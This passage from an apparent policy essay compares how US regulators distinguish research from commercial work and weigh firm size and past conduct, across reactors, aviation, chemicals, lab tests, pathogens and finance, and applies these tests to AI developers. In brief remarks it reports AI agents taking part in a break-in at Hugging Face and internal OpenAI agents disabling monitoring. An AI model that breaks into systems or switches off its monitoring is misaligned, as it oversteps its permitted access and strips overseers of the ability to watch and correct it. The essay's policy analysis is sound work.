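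The line between them depends on how the owner spends money. For many years a reactor counted as commercial if more than 50% of the annual cost of owning and running it went on making energy or goods for sale, or on selling services. Selling research, education or training didn't count. Congress loosened the test in 2019, to encourage private investment in research reactors, and rewrote it in 2024. The NRC brought its own regulation into line on 24 April 2026. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Class 103 licenses; for commercial and industrial facilities* (2026), a reactor that is useful for research now needs a commercial licence if either

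- more than 75% of its annual costs go on selling energy and other services, or
- more than 50% go on selling energy alone.

Suppose a university's reactor costs $10 million a year. The university spends $6 million of that on irradiating silicon for chip makers and $1 million on selling heat to a nearby factory. Commercial work makes up 70% of the total cost, including 10% for energy sales, so the university can keep its research licence, which it would have lost under the old rule. If it instead spent $5.5 million on selling heat and did no other commercial work, it would need a commercial licence, even though its total commercial share would be lower, at 55%.

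The change currently has little practical effect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission counted 32 research licensees, expected the rule to bring in no new applicants, and estimated the total savings at about $44,000. So the Commission has hardly had to apply the new test to an owner with a strong financial reason to remain classed as a research facility.

In the 1960s, US utilities built full-size nuclear power stations under research licences. Section 104(b) of the Atomic Energy Act then covered reactors used in research that would help demonstrate the "practical value" of nuclear power. The regulator, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), could issue a commercial licence only for a type of reactor it had already found to have practical value. The AEC took practical value to mean that the reactor could compete with conventional power stations on cost, and it wanted figures from larger plants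 before deciding.

By the middle of 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) still hadn't made that finding for any reactor. Its *Nuclear Reactors Built, Being Built, or Planned in the United States* (1970) lists 15 operable power stations on utility systems and none in the commercial category. The newest, Dresden 2 in Illinois, could produce 809 megawatts. In the same document, the AEC expected some nuclear stations, particularly those with the usual water-cooled design, to compete with conventional ones in their areas.

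The label mattered because the AEC had to consider competition before issuing a commercial licence but not a research one. Eleven North Carolina municipalities that bought electricity from Duke Power wanted a share in three large reactors the company planned, and argued that excluding them violated antitrust law. The AEC reviewed Duke's plans on safety and national security grounds but said it had no power to apply antitrust principles to a research licence. Municipal utilities in Massachusetts had the same problem with a plant in Vermont.

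In *Cities of Statesville v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1969), the D.C. Circuit upheld the AEC in both cases. The judges deferred to the agency's expertise and noted that some large utilities were still investing in an oil-fired plant. This was a reasonable reading of the statute, and nobody yet knew what electricity from very large reactors would cost. But the AEC had told Congress that the traditional reasoning behind the two kinds of licence was no longer realistic. The court said any change would have to come from Congress.

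Congress abolished the finding of practical value in December 1970 but let plants that already had research permits continue under the old section. According to a later D.C. Circuit decision, Florida Power & Light received research-type operating licences for three power reactors in 1972, 1973 and 1976 without any antitrust inquiry.

A test of this kind would favor AI developers. On the AEC's reasoning, OpenAI could cite its cash shortfall to argue that its technology hasn't yet shown it can cover its costs and is therefore still an experiment, however many people use it.

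Real research can also suffer from light oversight. In February 2021, fuel partly melted in a test reactor in Gaithersburg, Maryland. The reactor belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency with no shareholders. A month earlier, the operators had failed to latch a fuel element into place. It shifted, and when they restarted the reactor, the element didn't get enough cooling water. The radiation dose from the release was less than 0.5 millirem, against an annual limit of 100 for a member of the public, but the reactor stayed shut for more than two years.

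The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Special Inquiry into the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Oversight* (2023) found that inspectors had missed several warnings. In the five years before the accident, they had never watched the staff check the latches after refuelling. The NRC's procedures allotted four hours to inspecting fuel movements, which one official called "totally inadequate" for a facility like NIST's. The programme's last major revision was in 2004.

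The minimum-regulation clause is not to blame for all of this, since the law already allowed inspectors to time a visit to coincide with refuelling. But an agency that regards a group of facilities as low-risk will probably also be slow to update its procedures for them. One senior NRC executive suggested that the agency might have given this part of the inspection manual lower priority than others.

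### Aircraft

In aviation, the rules depend mostly on whether a flight is paid for, so the same pilot can fly the same aircraft on the same route under quite different rules. Part 91 of the FAA's regulations covers ordinary private flying. Part 135 adds requirements for charter flights and small commuter services, and Part 121 adds more for most scheduled airlines. A private pilot can qualify with 40 flight hours, while an airline co-pilot normally needs 1,500. In thick fog, a private owner qualified to fly on instruments may legally attempt a takeoff that would be forbidden on a charter flight in the same aircraft.

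A private pilot generally may not carry passengers for "compensation or hire", and the FAA interprets those words broadly. It has treated free flying time as compensation, because pilots usually have to pay for the hours they need to advance. Friends may split certain costs, but the pilot must pay at least an equal share. If a pilot and three friends take a trip that costs $400 in fuel and aircraft rental, the pilot must pay at least $100.

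The FAA also asks whether an operator offers flights to the public. Flytenow ran a website where private pilots posted planned trips and strangers could join by paying part of the cost. The pilots made no profit, but the FAA said they would be acting as airlines without the necessary certificates, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2015.

This makes sense if payment is a proxy for public exposure. Someone who flies with a friend has some idea of how careful the friend is, but a stranger who buys a seat can't inspect the engine or the pilot's training records, so the regulator checks them instead.

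Companies have still found ways to sell seats under the lighter rules. In March 2018 a sightseeing helicopter crashed into New York's East River after a passenger's safety tether caught on the lever that shuts off the fuel. The pilot escaped, but all five passengers drowned because they couldn't get out of their harnesses quickly. They had bought tickets to take photographs through the open doors. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, concluded that the companies involved had exploited an exception for aerial photography to fly under Part 91, with less oversight. The exception makes sense for a surveyor who hires a helicopter to map a coastline, but very little sense for tourists taking photographs with their phones.

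The rules for experimental aircraft are a closer parallel to research. A manufacturer can test a new design before the FAA has certified it as safe, but it generally can't carry paying passengers, and it can't fly over densely populated areas without special permission. The second restriction protects people on the ground, who aren't customers, so it would make no sense to drop it for an aircraft whose owner had no plans to sell anything.

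Hundreds of millions of people use AI chatbots without paying, and a company can let anyone download a model's weights for free. A rule that copied only the payment test would cover neither.

### Chemicals

Chemical regulators rely more on scale. Since 1990 OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, has had a separate standard for laboratories that handle hazardous chemicals. It covers work on a "laboratory scale", meaning that the containers are "designed to be easily and safely manipulated by one person", and excludes workplaces that produce commercial quantities. The work must also involve several chemicals or procedures, must not be part of a production process or simulate one, and must take place where protective equipment is available and in common use.

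A laboratory that meets this definition is exempt from many of OSHA's detailed rules for particular substances, but it must still keep workers' exposure within the legal limits. In exchange, it must write a safety plan and appoint someone qualified to oversee it. The exemption makes sense because a factory may handle the same three chemicals for twenty years, so a detailed rule about each is worth learning. A research chemist may handle fifty in a month, in tiny amounts, and some of them may be newly created.

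The definition doesn't mention profit. A drug company's research laboratory can qualify, and a university workshop that makes chemicals in bulk for sale can't.

But an amount that one person can easily carry can still be very dangerous. In January 2010, a graduate student at Texas Tech University was grinding an explosive compound when it detonated. He lost three fingers, burned his hands and face, and injured an eye. His supervisors had set an informal limit of 100 milligrams, but he and another student had made about 10 grams, a hundred times as much. The Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, pointed out that OSHA had written the laboratory standard mainly to protect people from poisonous exposure, not explosions. The scale test works for hazards that grow gradually with the amount a worker breathes or touches, but much less well when a few grams can cause serious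 injury.

The Toxic Substances Control Act has a different research exemption. A company that wants to manufacture a new chemical must normally notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days ahead, and since 2016 it has also had to wait for the agency to decide whether the chemical poses an unreasonable risk. A company that makes the chemical only in "small quantities" and solely for research and development is exempt from both requirements, but a technically qualified person must supervise the work, and the company must tell those who handle the chemical about any known risks.

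The EPA defines "small" as no more than is reasonably necessary for the research, so the amount allowed depends on the project. A chemist studying a new dye may need five grams, while an engineer testing a factory process may need five tonnes, and both can claim the exemption. The research can also have a commercial purpose, since the Act expressly includes work to develop a product. The chemical loses its exemption once the company starts making it for ordinary commercial use.

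This flexibility is useful for researchers, but it depends on companies judging honestly what their research requires, since they don't have to apply to the EPA first. An AI law with the same wording would exempt almost any training run, because a developer can always say, probably truthfully, that it needed a model that large to find out what such a model can do.

### Medical tests

American drug law requires extra caution when research involves people. A company that wants to try an unapproved drug on volunteers must first send its plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and normally wait 30 days, during which the FDA can stop the trial. The company may not advertise the drug as safe or effective for the use it is studying and needs permission to charge for it.

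The rules are less settled for medical tests. A company that sells a testing kit to hospitals is plainly a manufacturer, and the FDA regulates the kit as a medical device. But a single laboratory can also design a test, make it, and run it on patients' samples, which the FDA calls a *laboratory developed test*. For decades the agency claimed the authority to regulate these tests but mostly chose not to use it. When Congress gave it power over medical devices in 1976, laboratory developed tests were usually simple and run by a hospital for its own patients.

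That changed as commercial laboratories grew. One company might sell a cancer test to 100 hospitals that each use it 1,000 times a year, while a laboratory receives 100,000 samples a year by post and tests them itself. A flaw in either test would mislead the same number of patients, but only the company selling to hospitals needed the FDA's approval or clearance. The laboratory still had to follow a 1988 law on laboratory quality, but the other federal officials who enforce that law check whether the laboratory works competently and don't usually decide before a test goes on sale whether its results are medically meaningful.

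In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule stating that a laboratory can be a manufacturer. It planned to phase in most of its device requirements over four years for tests that laboratories design themselves, and estimated that laboratories were offering roughly 80,000 of these tests. It intended to stay lenient in some cases, including when a hospital's own laboratory designed a test for its patients because nothing suitable was on the market. So the FDA gave some weight to the difference between a hospital serving its patients and a national business.

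Two groups representing laboratories sued, and on 31 March 2025 a federal judge in Texas, Sean Jordan, struck the rule down. He held that a medical device is a physical article and that a laboratory running a test provides a professional service. Congress had dealt with such services in the 1988 law. The FDA didn't appeal, and it restored the old wording of its regulation that September.

Evidence supported both sides of the dispute. FDA officials reported that, of the first 125 requests from laboratories to offer COVID-19 tests, 82 had problems with the test's design or the evidence that it worked. The blood-testing company Theranos ran its unreliable finger-prick tests in its own laboratory, sold them to the public, and later had to void two years of results from its machines. On the other hand, university laboratories had COVID-19 tests ready in February 2020, while the federal government's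 own kits were faulty, and the FDA delayed them by weeks because it initially insisted on authorising each test. Theranos is also an imperfect argument for the rule, because inspectors acting under the 1988 law found the dangerous deficiencies in its laboratory.

The case is a warning for anyone drafting an AI law. A developer that sells access to its model over the internet resembles the laboratory that takes samples by post, because customers send in their questions and the model never leaves the developer's computers, while a developer that lets people download the weights resembles the company that sells kits. If a legislature wrote its safety rules for AI "products", a company like OpenAI could argue that it only provides a service. Its success would depend on the wording of the statute, but the same argument has succeeded once against an agency with nearly fifty years' experience regulating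 devices.

### Dangerous pathogens

Biosafety law contains both a rule based on hazard and a rule based on funding, so it gives the best comparison between them.

The US Federal Select Agent Program bases its rules on hazard. The government keeps a list of *select agents*, which are pathogens and toxins that could seriously threaten people, animals or crops, such as anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus. Anyone who wants to possess, use or transfer one must normally register with the program, let the FBI vet the people who will have access to it, and accept inspections. These requirements apply equally to universities, companies and government agencies, whether or not they hope to sell anything. The exemptions, such as those for small amounts of some toxins, also depend mainly on the danger.

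A list can't include an organism that nobody has made or thought of yet. It also works only if officials know what is in the tube. In 2015 the American military discovered that one of its laboratories, at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, had for years been sending out anthrax spores that it believed were dead. Dead spores aren't select agents, so the recipients hadn't needed to register. Some of the spores were alive, and they had gone to well over a hundred laboratories. Nobody is known to have fallen ill. The program later required laboratories to prove that their methods of killing such organisms work.

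The funding rule is the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Guidelines, which cover research with artificially altered or synthetic genetic material. They set containment requirements for each kind of experiment and require a local committee to review the work. An institution that receives NIH money for such research must follow the guidelines in all its research of this kind, including projects funded by companies or private donors. A private firm that takes no such money can follow them voluntarily.

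Two laboratories could therefore carry out the same experiment on the same virus, and only the one at a university would have to submit it to a safety committee. The difference arose because the NIH could attach conditions to its grants in 1976 without waiting for Congress to pass a law. Those conditions covered nearly everyone when most of this research took place in universities, but they cover a smaller part of the field now that biotechnology companies do so much of it.

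A funding rule can miss private laboratories, and a warehouse in Reedley, California, was an extreme example. In December 2022 a city code officer noticed a garden hose running into the supposedly vacant building. Inside, she found an unlicensed laboratory with hundreds of mice and containers labelled with the names of infectious diseases. It belonged to a private company that made medical test kits. Federal health officials said they had found no select agents, but a congressional committee criticised them for relying on labels without testing the samples. The company had no federal grant that could be withdrawn, and apparently no federal official had been responsible for checking on it.

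Extending the rules to private firms needn't drive them away. In 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the NIH Guidelines compulsory for all recombinant DNA research within its limits, whoever funded it. The city later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. This doesn't prove that the ordinance helped, since Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also attracted companies. But companies evidently found the ordinance tolerable, and some may have preferred one clear rule to disputes with residents. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to plan how the federal government could oversee dangerous biological research that it doesn't fund, which suggests that the gap worries even people who are usually sceptical of regulation.

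### The nuclear test applied to an AI developer

The nuclear cost test draws the most precise of these lines, so I'll apply it to an imaginary AI developer. Suppose the company takes in $25 billion a year, 90% of it from selling access to its models, and spends $40 billion. Most people would call that a business. Applying the test means treating the whole company as one reactor and model access as a service other than energy, so the limit is 75%.

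The main difficulty is how to classify training. A developer trains a model partly to learn something and partly to have something to sell.

| Annual spending | Amount | Commercial if training is research | Commercial if training is production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running models for paying customers | $12 billion | $12 billion | $12 billion |
| Sales and customer support | $3 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion |
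| Running models for free users | $5 billion | None | None |
| Training new models | $14 billion | None | $14 billion |
| Other experiments, including safety research | $6 billion | None | None |
| Total | $40 billion | $15 billion (37.5%) | $29 billion (72.5%) |

Neither total is above 75%, so this company would count as a research organisation under the current rule. It would have been commercial under the old 50% rule if training counted as production. If the test used income, as people often assume it does, the company would be 90% commercial.

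The wording that Congress adopted in 2019 and replaced in 2024 would have given an even odder result, because the company could have strengthened its claim to be doing research by losing more money. That wording limited how much of its annual costs a licensee could recover through sales. This company recovers $22.5 billion of its $40 billion in costs, or about 56%, from selling access, and investors cover most of the rest, so it would count as research. If it broke even, with $40 billion of income and still 90% from access, it would recover 90% of its costs through sales and count as commercial.

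The 2024 version has a similar weakness. If the developer doubled its spending on training to $28 billion, its total costs would rise to $54 billion, and with training classed as research its commercial share would fall from 37.5% to about 28%. A developer racing to build larger models would therefore look less commercial the more it spent on training them. Access sold for research doesn't count as commercial either, so selling it to universities or to a drug company's scientists would lower the share further. Serving free users would also lower the share, unless the company shows them advertisements, in which case a regulator would have to decide how much of the cost of serving them to count as the cost of selling advertising.

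A regulator could fix some of this with better accounting rules, but the comparison with reactors has deeper problems. Modern research reactors are nearly all small, so a regulator who goes easier on them is usually going easier on the smaller hazard. NIST's reactor produces 20 megawatts of heat, while one of the reactors that Duke Power built under a research licence was designed for 2,452 megawatts. In AI, the research model is often the more capable one, because a developer normally tests its best model internally before selling it. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in ran on an internal model.

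The owner of a research reactor also can't switch to commercial operation at will. When Congress debated the 1954 Act, Representative Sterling Cole, one of its main authors, said he didn't intend a research licence ever to "ripen" into a commercial one. An owner who wanted to go commercial would have to apply again like everybody else. An AI developer can turn a research model into a product whenever it decides to release it, and the model's capabilities may be the same before and after. Requiring a second application at that point would be useful, but it would come too late for anything the model did during testing.

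The reactor test also applies to a single facility, but an AI developer could train its models in one data centre and serve customers from another, making the first purely research and the second purely commercial. It could also switch the same chips between training and serving customers from hour to hour. Unlike a reactor, a model can also be copied. A developer that gave away its weights might have no sales at all, while people made thousands of copies that neither it nor a regulator could recall.

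Reactors under the lighter nuclear licence still need permission and inspections. If a legislature borrowed the cost test for AI without those requirements, a company that qualified as research would face far less oversight than the smallest university reactor.

A commercial-share test could still be useful for rules that exist because a company sells things, such as those on billing, advertising or competition. The distinction between research and commercial licences had roughly this role in the 1960s, when the AEC reviewed the safety of Duke Power's reactors under a research licence and only the antitrust review depended on the type of licence. For rules about containing a dangerous model, the select agent program is a closer match, because it applies to whoever holds the pathogen. But it relies on holders knowing what they have, which would be a bigger problem in AI. Microbiologists can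 usually identify anthrax by testing for it, whereas a developer may not know what dangerous things a new model can do until it has trained the model and examined it for months.

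## How regulators use a firm's size and past conduct

A regulator can look up an AI developer's size and past conduct while the developer is still finding out what its new model can do. Regulators in other industries rely on both, partly because the information is easy to collect. They can use a firm's size to estimate roughly how much damage its failure could do, and its record to estimate how likely a failure is.

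### MetLife and the Financial Stability Oversight Council

In September 2008 the US government rescued the insurance group AIG, because banks around the world relied on AIG to pay them if their investments went bad. AIG was bigger than most banks, but the Federal Reserve, which supervises large banking groups, had no authority over it. Congress closed that gap with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The Council can place a *nonbank*, such as an insurer or an asset manager, under the Federal Reserve's supervision. People usually call a nonbank supervised in this way a systemically important financial institution, or SIFI.

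A company is eligible if at least 85% of its revenue or assets come from financial activities. According to the Federal Register (2026), two-thirds of the Council's voting members, including the chair, must then find that either serious financial trouble at the company or its size, connections or mix of activities could threaten the country's financial stability. The Act lists ten factors to weigh, including the company's debts and how closely other agencies already regulate it. In practice, the Council considered size first. Under its 2012 guidance, it began with companies that had at least $50 billion of assets and also crossed one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion of debt.

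The Federal Reserve must then set stricter rules for how much of its owners' money the company keeps to absorb losses, how much cash it can raise quickly, how it manages risk, and how it could close down without harming others.

In July 2013 the Council told the insurer MetLife that it was a candidate for designation. MetLife met the Council's staff 12 times and gave them more than 21,000 pages. In December 2014 the Council voted 9 to 1 to designate it. MetLife sued, and Courthouse News reported that it accused the Council of "unsupported guesswork" and of fixating on its size.

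Judge Rosemary Collyer cancelled the designation in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (Collyer, 2016). Her first ground was that the Council had broken its own guidance in two ways. It had promised to assess how vulnerable a company was to financial trouble, but with MetLife it assumed the trouble and studied the consequences. It had also defined a threat as significant damage to the broader economy, but it never estimated the losses that would cause such damage. For example, it noted that investors holding $30.6 billion of one type of MetLife security could lose money, without working out how much they would lose or what would happen next. It also declined to subtract $48.7 billion of collateral, which MetLife's creditors could keep if it didn't pay. An agency may change its guidance if it admits the change and gives good reasons, but the Council insisted it had changed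 nothing.

Her second ground was that the Council had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The company put the cost at billions of dollars and argued that this would weaken an insurer that designation was meant to make safer.

Collyer held that MetLife was eligible for designation, and her ruling didn't find that the company was harmless or that the law forbids designation by size. She also remarked that the Council's reasoning would have suited the Act's other test, about size and connections, which the Council hadn't used. Her complaint that the Council broke its own guidance seems right to me as a matter of fairness, since a company should be able to read the test it has to pass. Her demand for estimates is more troublesome, because large insurers seldom collapse and any estimate of the chance would have been partly a guess.

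Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), a law firm, reports that the government dropped its appeal after a change of administration and that none of the four companies the Council designated in 2013 and 2014 is still a SIFI. One of them, GE Capital, earned its release by selling most of its business, which is some evidence that designation gives a company a reason to become less dangerous.

The Council's guidance has changed with the politics. Under the 2019 version, the Council was to deal with risky activities first, single out a company only as a last resort, and weigh costs and benefits. The 2023 version removed these requirements, and a March 2026 proposal would restore them. The proposal would also raise the threshold from substantial impairment of the financial system to "severe damage" to the economy, and would normally give a company or its regulators 180 days to fix a problem before an in-depth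 review. In July the Council was still working on the final text, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). Meanwhile, the Council has not used its power to designate companies. Government auditors reported in CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) that its designations committee never met between December 2019 and July 2024, although the committee's charter called for quarterly meetings. No company had come up for designation, and the auditors said other committees were watching for threats.

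Dodd-Frank used size more directly for banks, setting stricter standards for any group with more than $50 billion in assets. Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion in 2018 but left the Federal Reserve some discretion over groups above $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion at the end of 2022, so it faced lighter rules than the largest banks. When it failed in March 2023, officials thought the danger to other banks was serious enough to justify protecting even its uninsured depositors.

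An AI regulator that copied the Council would have trouble keeping up with frontier developers. The Council took 17 months to designate MetLife, and a court undid the decision 15 months later. A frontier developer can release several models in that time. The regulator would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and a developer's lawyers could challenge whatever estimate it used. A legislature could avoid many of these problems by writing the test and its consequences into the law, so that an agency needn't prove the danger separately for each company.

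### Rules for activities and rules for firms

The 2019 and 2026 versions of the guidance reflect many bankers' view that regulators should look at what companies do, not what kind of company they are. In 2018 Agustín Carstens, then head of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, said that "same risk, same regulation" should apply to banks and financial technology firms that offer similar services and take similar risks (quoted in the eGrow Foundation's *Same Function, Same Risks, Same Regulation*). Banks like the idea because technology companies have been moving into payments and lending without a bank's obligations.

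Restoy (2021), who chaired the BIS's Financial Stability Institute, argued in *Regulating fintech*, a speech to members of the European Parliament, that the slogan can mislead. His point can be illustrated with two lenders that each lend $100 million to the same kind of customer. The first lends its shareholders' money. The second lends $8 million from shareholders and $92 million from depositors, who can ask for their money back at any time. If borrowers fail to repay $20 million, the first lender's shareholders take the loss. At the second, shareholders lose their entire $8 million and depositors lose $12 million, so depositors will rush to withdraw what they can, perhaps from other banks as well. Both lenders carry out the same activity, but the second needs a special rule because it combines lending with taking deposits.

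He concluded that equal rules make sense for consumer protection and for preventing money laundering, since a customer misled by a bank is no worse off than one misled by a technology company. But he thought rules for the whole firm were necessary where the danger comes from a combination of activities, and he wanted more of them for big technology companies. Carstens, whose phrase supporters of equal rules often quote, didn't think activity-based rules were enough either. In *Regulating big techs in finance*, Carstens, Claessens and colleagues (2021) saw room for firm-wide rules because of big technology companies' market power and control of data.

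Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022) made the distinction more exact in *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* by classifying a rule according to what a regulator has to look at to set it. A rule that nobody may borrow more than 80% of a house's price is activity-based, because a regulator can set it by looking at mortgages alone. A rule about how much shareholders' money a bank must have is entity-based, because it depends on all the bank's loans and how the bank funds them. They think activity-based rules work best when the breakdown of an activity is itself the danger and a regulator can deal with it separately. They prefer entity-based rules when the danger is that a firm doing several things will fail, though regulators can use both kinds.

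They also argue that activity-based rules don't treat competitors equally, contrary to common belief. If one company handles 40% of a country's payments and another handles 1%, an outage at the first does far more harm. A regulator worried about the whole economy should hold the larger company to a stricter standard, even though both do the same thing.

This reasoning only partly applies to AI. Rules on false advertising or on a model's dangerous abilities can apply to any developer. But a frontier developer also combines activities that can undermine one another. It trains a new model, uses copies of existing ones to write code and monitor other agents, and may keep the valuable weights on the same network. OpenAI, for example, reported that internal agents had been able to disable monitoring. A regulator that tested each model separately could miss this kind of problem.

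That is a good argument for some firm-wide rules on security and monitoring, but not for basing them on size, since a developer with 200 employees could combine all these activities. Financial regulators worry about size because a large firm's collapse is itself the harm they want to prevent. An AI developer's bankruptcy would inconvenience its customers and hurt its investors, but it wouldn't by itself cause a harm such as a cyberattack.

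### Reactors, factories and aircraft

Some regulators are beginning to give a firm's record more weight than its size. On 2 December 2026 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises many American banks, said it would replace a $10 billion asset threshold in one of its consumer protection programmes with risk-based criteria. According to National Law Review's *FDIC Shifts Consumer Compliance Exams Toward Legal Violations and Consumer Harm* (2026), the agency's examiners will consider past results when deciding what to test, and the agency will generally take enforcement action when a bank repeats a violation.

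The NRC, the nuclear regulator, has the most systematic approach. Since 2000 it has scored commercial reactors on inspection findings and on statistics the owners report, such as unplanned shutdowns. Each result gets a colour, from green for very little added risk through white and yellow to red. For many findings, the NRC estimates how much the fault raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor's core. An increase of less than 1 in a million is green, and one of more than 1 in 10,000 is red.

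The NRC uses a table called the *action matrix* to decide how to respond to these colours. A plant with only green results gets the standard inspections. A white result brings an extra inspection of the problem, and a yellow one brings a broader inspection and more senior officials. After a red result or repeated serious problems, a large team examines the whole plant. If a plant falls in the last column of the table, its owner is not allowed to run the reactor. Because the NRC publishes the table, owners can work out in advance what another bad finding would mean for them.

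The results depend on the quality of the inspections. Early in 2002, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had green results. That March, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, and only a lining less than a centimetre thick held in the pressurised water. The corrosion had gone on for years, and the owner had given the NRC inaccurate information about its own inspections.

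OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, runs separate programmes for employers with good and bad safety records. Under its Voluntary Protection Programs, begun in 1982, a workplace with a strong safety system and an injury rate below its industry's average can avoid routine inspections, though OSHA still inspects after a complaint or a death. The Severe Violator Enforcement Program, begun in 2010, covers employers that broke the rules wilfully or repeatedly in serious cases. OSHA publishes their names, reinspects them, and may inspect their other sites. An employer normally stays in the programme for about three years.

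A firm can keep the rewards for good conduct after its conduct worsens. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that workers had died at 30 sites in the voluntary programme in under six years. Some of those sites kept their status even though OSHA had found serious violations there.

The FAA lets aircraft manufacturers do part of its certification work. Boeing employees check designs and sign certificates on the FAA's behalf. This saves public money and uses people who know the aircraft well. But when the FAA certified the 737 MAX, it let Boeing do much of the review of MCAS, the software that pushed the nose down in both fatal crashes. Boeing admitted in a 2021 criminal settlement that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about how the software worked.

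The FAA gradually withdrew the privileges from Boeing, which had spent decades earning its trust. In November 2019 it took over issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. After a panel blew off an aircraft in January 2024, it sent more inspectors to Boeing's factories and limited 737 MAX production to 38 a month. In September 2025, nearly six years after the first withdrawal, it returned part of the certificate work, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks. But 346 people had died before the FAA withdrew anything, so the correction came too late for the rare failure the system most needed to prevent.

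### Consent orders

For most unfair or deceptive practices, the FTC can't fine a company for a first offence. Instead, the company usually settles by signing a *consent order*, a binding agreement to change its conduct and accept outside checks, often for 20 years. If it breaks the order, the FTC can seek more than $50,000 for each violation, which adds up quickly for a company with millions of users.

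| Company | First order | What the FTC objected to | Penalty for breaking the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2011 | Using Gmail users' information to start a social network | $22.5 million in 2012, for misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking |
| Twitter | 2011 | Weak security that let intruders take over accounts | $150 million in 2022, for aiming advertisements with phone numbers and email addresses that users gave for security |
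| Facebook | 2012 | Sharing information that users had been told they could keep private | $5 billion in 2019, for misleading users about their control over their information |

All three companies broke their orders, so an order doesn't guarantee better behaviour. Google's penalty came to about four hours of its revenue that year. Facebook's was about 9% of its 2018 revenue. Facebook also had to create an independent privacy committee of its board, and Zuckerberg had to certify compliance personally.

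The outside checks were weak too. Facebook's assessor, the accounting firm PwC, reported that the company's privacy controls were working effectively in the two years to February 2017, even though Facebook had learned in 2015 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained data on its users. An assessor who checks whether a company follows its own procedures may miss that the procedures don't work.

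### Why being caught should cost more than the fine

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite give the standard account of why a regulator should react to a firm's behaviour. They describe a pyramid in which the regulator starts at the bottom by explaining and persuading. If that fails, it moves up through warnings and fines to criminal charges, and at the top it takes away the firm's licence. It moves back down if the firm cooperates. They argue that starting with punishment antagonises firms that would have obeyed willingly, but that other firms will exploit a regulator who only persuades. The severe penalties at the top make persuasion at the bottom work, provided firms believe the regulator would use them.

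Moving up the enforcement pyramid takes several rounds, which is too slow if an early violation could kill people. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black pointed out in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that a regulator dealing with catastrophic risks may have to begin near the top. This suggests starting at the bottom when an AI developer files late reports or poor paperwork, but not when it wants to run a dangerous model without safeguards.

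In *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988), the economist Winston Harrington tried to explain why most American factories seemed to obey pollution rules although inspections were rare and fines small. In his model, the regulator divides firms into two groups and inspects the first lightly. A firm caught breaking the rules moves to the second group, where inspections are frequent and penalties heavier, and it has to comply to return to the first. Firms in the first group therefore obey partly to avoid being moved to the second.

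In a simplified example, complying costs a firm $10 million a year, the fine for cheating is $20 million, and the regulator inspects one year in five. If the fine is the only penalty, cheating costs an average of $4 million a year, so the firm cheats because that is less than the cost of complying.

Now add ten years of strict oversight after each conviction, at $25 million a year, which includes the cost of complying. On average a cheating firm gets away with it for five years, counting the year it is caught, and then spends ten under oversight. Over that 15-year cycle it pays one fine and ten years of oversight costs:

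(20 + 10 × 25) / 15 = 270 / 15 = $18 million a year

Complying costs only $10 million, so the firm complies. The fine hasn't changed and the regulator inspects no more firms in the first group than before.

The result depends on the firm caring about the future. The table shows what happens if it looks only a few years ahead.

| Years the firm looks ahead | Cost of complying | Expected cost of cheating |
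|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | $4 million |
| 2 | $20 million | $12.2 million |
| 3 | $30 million | $23.8 million |
| 4 | $40 million | $38 million |
| 5 | $50 million | $54.4 million |

A firm complies if it looks five years ahead but still cheats if it looks only four. This is a serious problem in AI. Brockman's memo told OpenAI's teams to plan around six months, and a developer that expects the race to be over in two years has little reason to fear an inspection in year eight. To deter such firms, a regulator needs quick consequences, such as an immediate pause on a model's release.

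The example also assumes that an inspector always notices cheating. If inspectors notice it only one time in five, a firm gets away with it for 25 years on average. Cheating then costs 270 / 35, or about $7.7 million a year, and is profitable again. Inspectors do miss things, as they did at Davis-Besse, and they have had much more practice with reactors than anyone has with AI agents.

Harrington's scheme also saves inspectors' time by concentrating inspections on firms that have cheated, which matters for an agency responsible for thousands of factories. The United States has about five frontier developers, so a regulator could inspect them all closely and needn't inspect a developer much less because it has a good record.

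### Long records and short ones

Google and Meta have dealt with privacy, competition and consumer regulators for many years, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have much shorter records. It isn't obvious whose record a regulator should prefer. The older companies' violations are evidence of how well their managers keep promises to the government, but they are little evidence of whether engineers can contain an AI agent. If a newer company has a clean record, that may be mainly because nobody has investigated it.

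Companies also merge and people move between them, so a regulator would have to decide whether a record belongs to the legal entity, the owner or the people who do the work. xAI merged in 2025 with X, formerly Twitter, so SpaceX's AI business includes the successor to a company whose 2022 order was written to last 20 years. Anthropic's founders learned much of their trade at OpenAI. The owner and senior managers matter most if the company decided to ignore a rule, while its technical systems matter most if it failed to notice a problem.

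A few years without a serious accident are weak evidence that a firm is safe. A firm with a 45% chance of a serious accident each year would still go five years without one about one time in twenty. By the usual statistical standard, five accident-free years therefore rule out only annual risks above about 45%, while 30 such years rule out risks above about 10%. The calculation also assumes that the firm's work stays the same, which makes a firm with a long record look safer than that record justifies. A year without accidents in 2023, when developers mostly ran chatbots, is poor evidence about the safety of agents in 2026.

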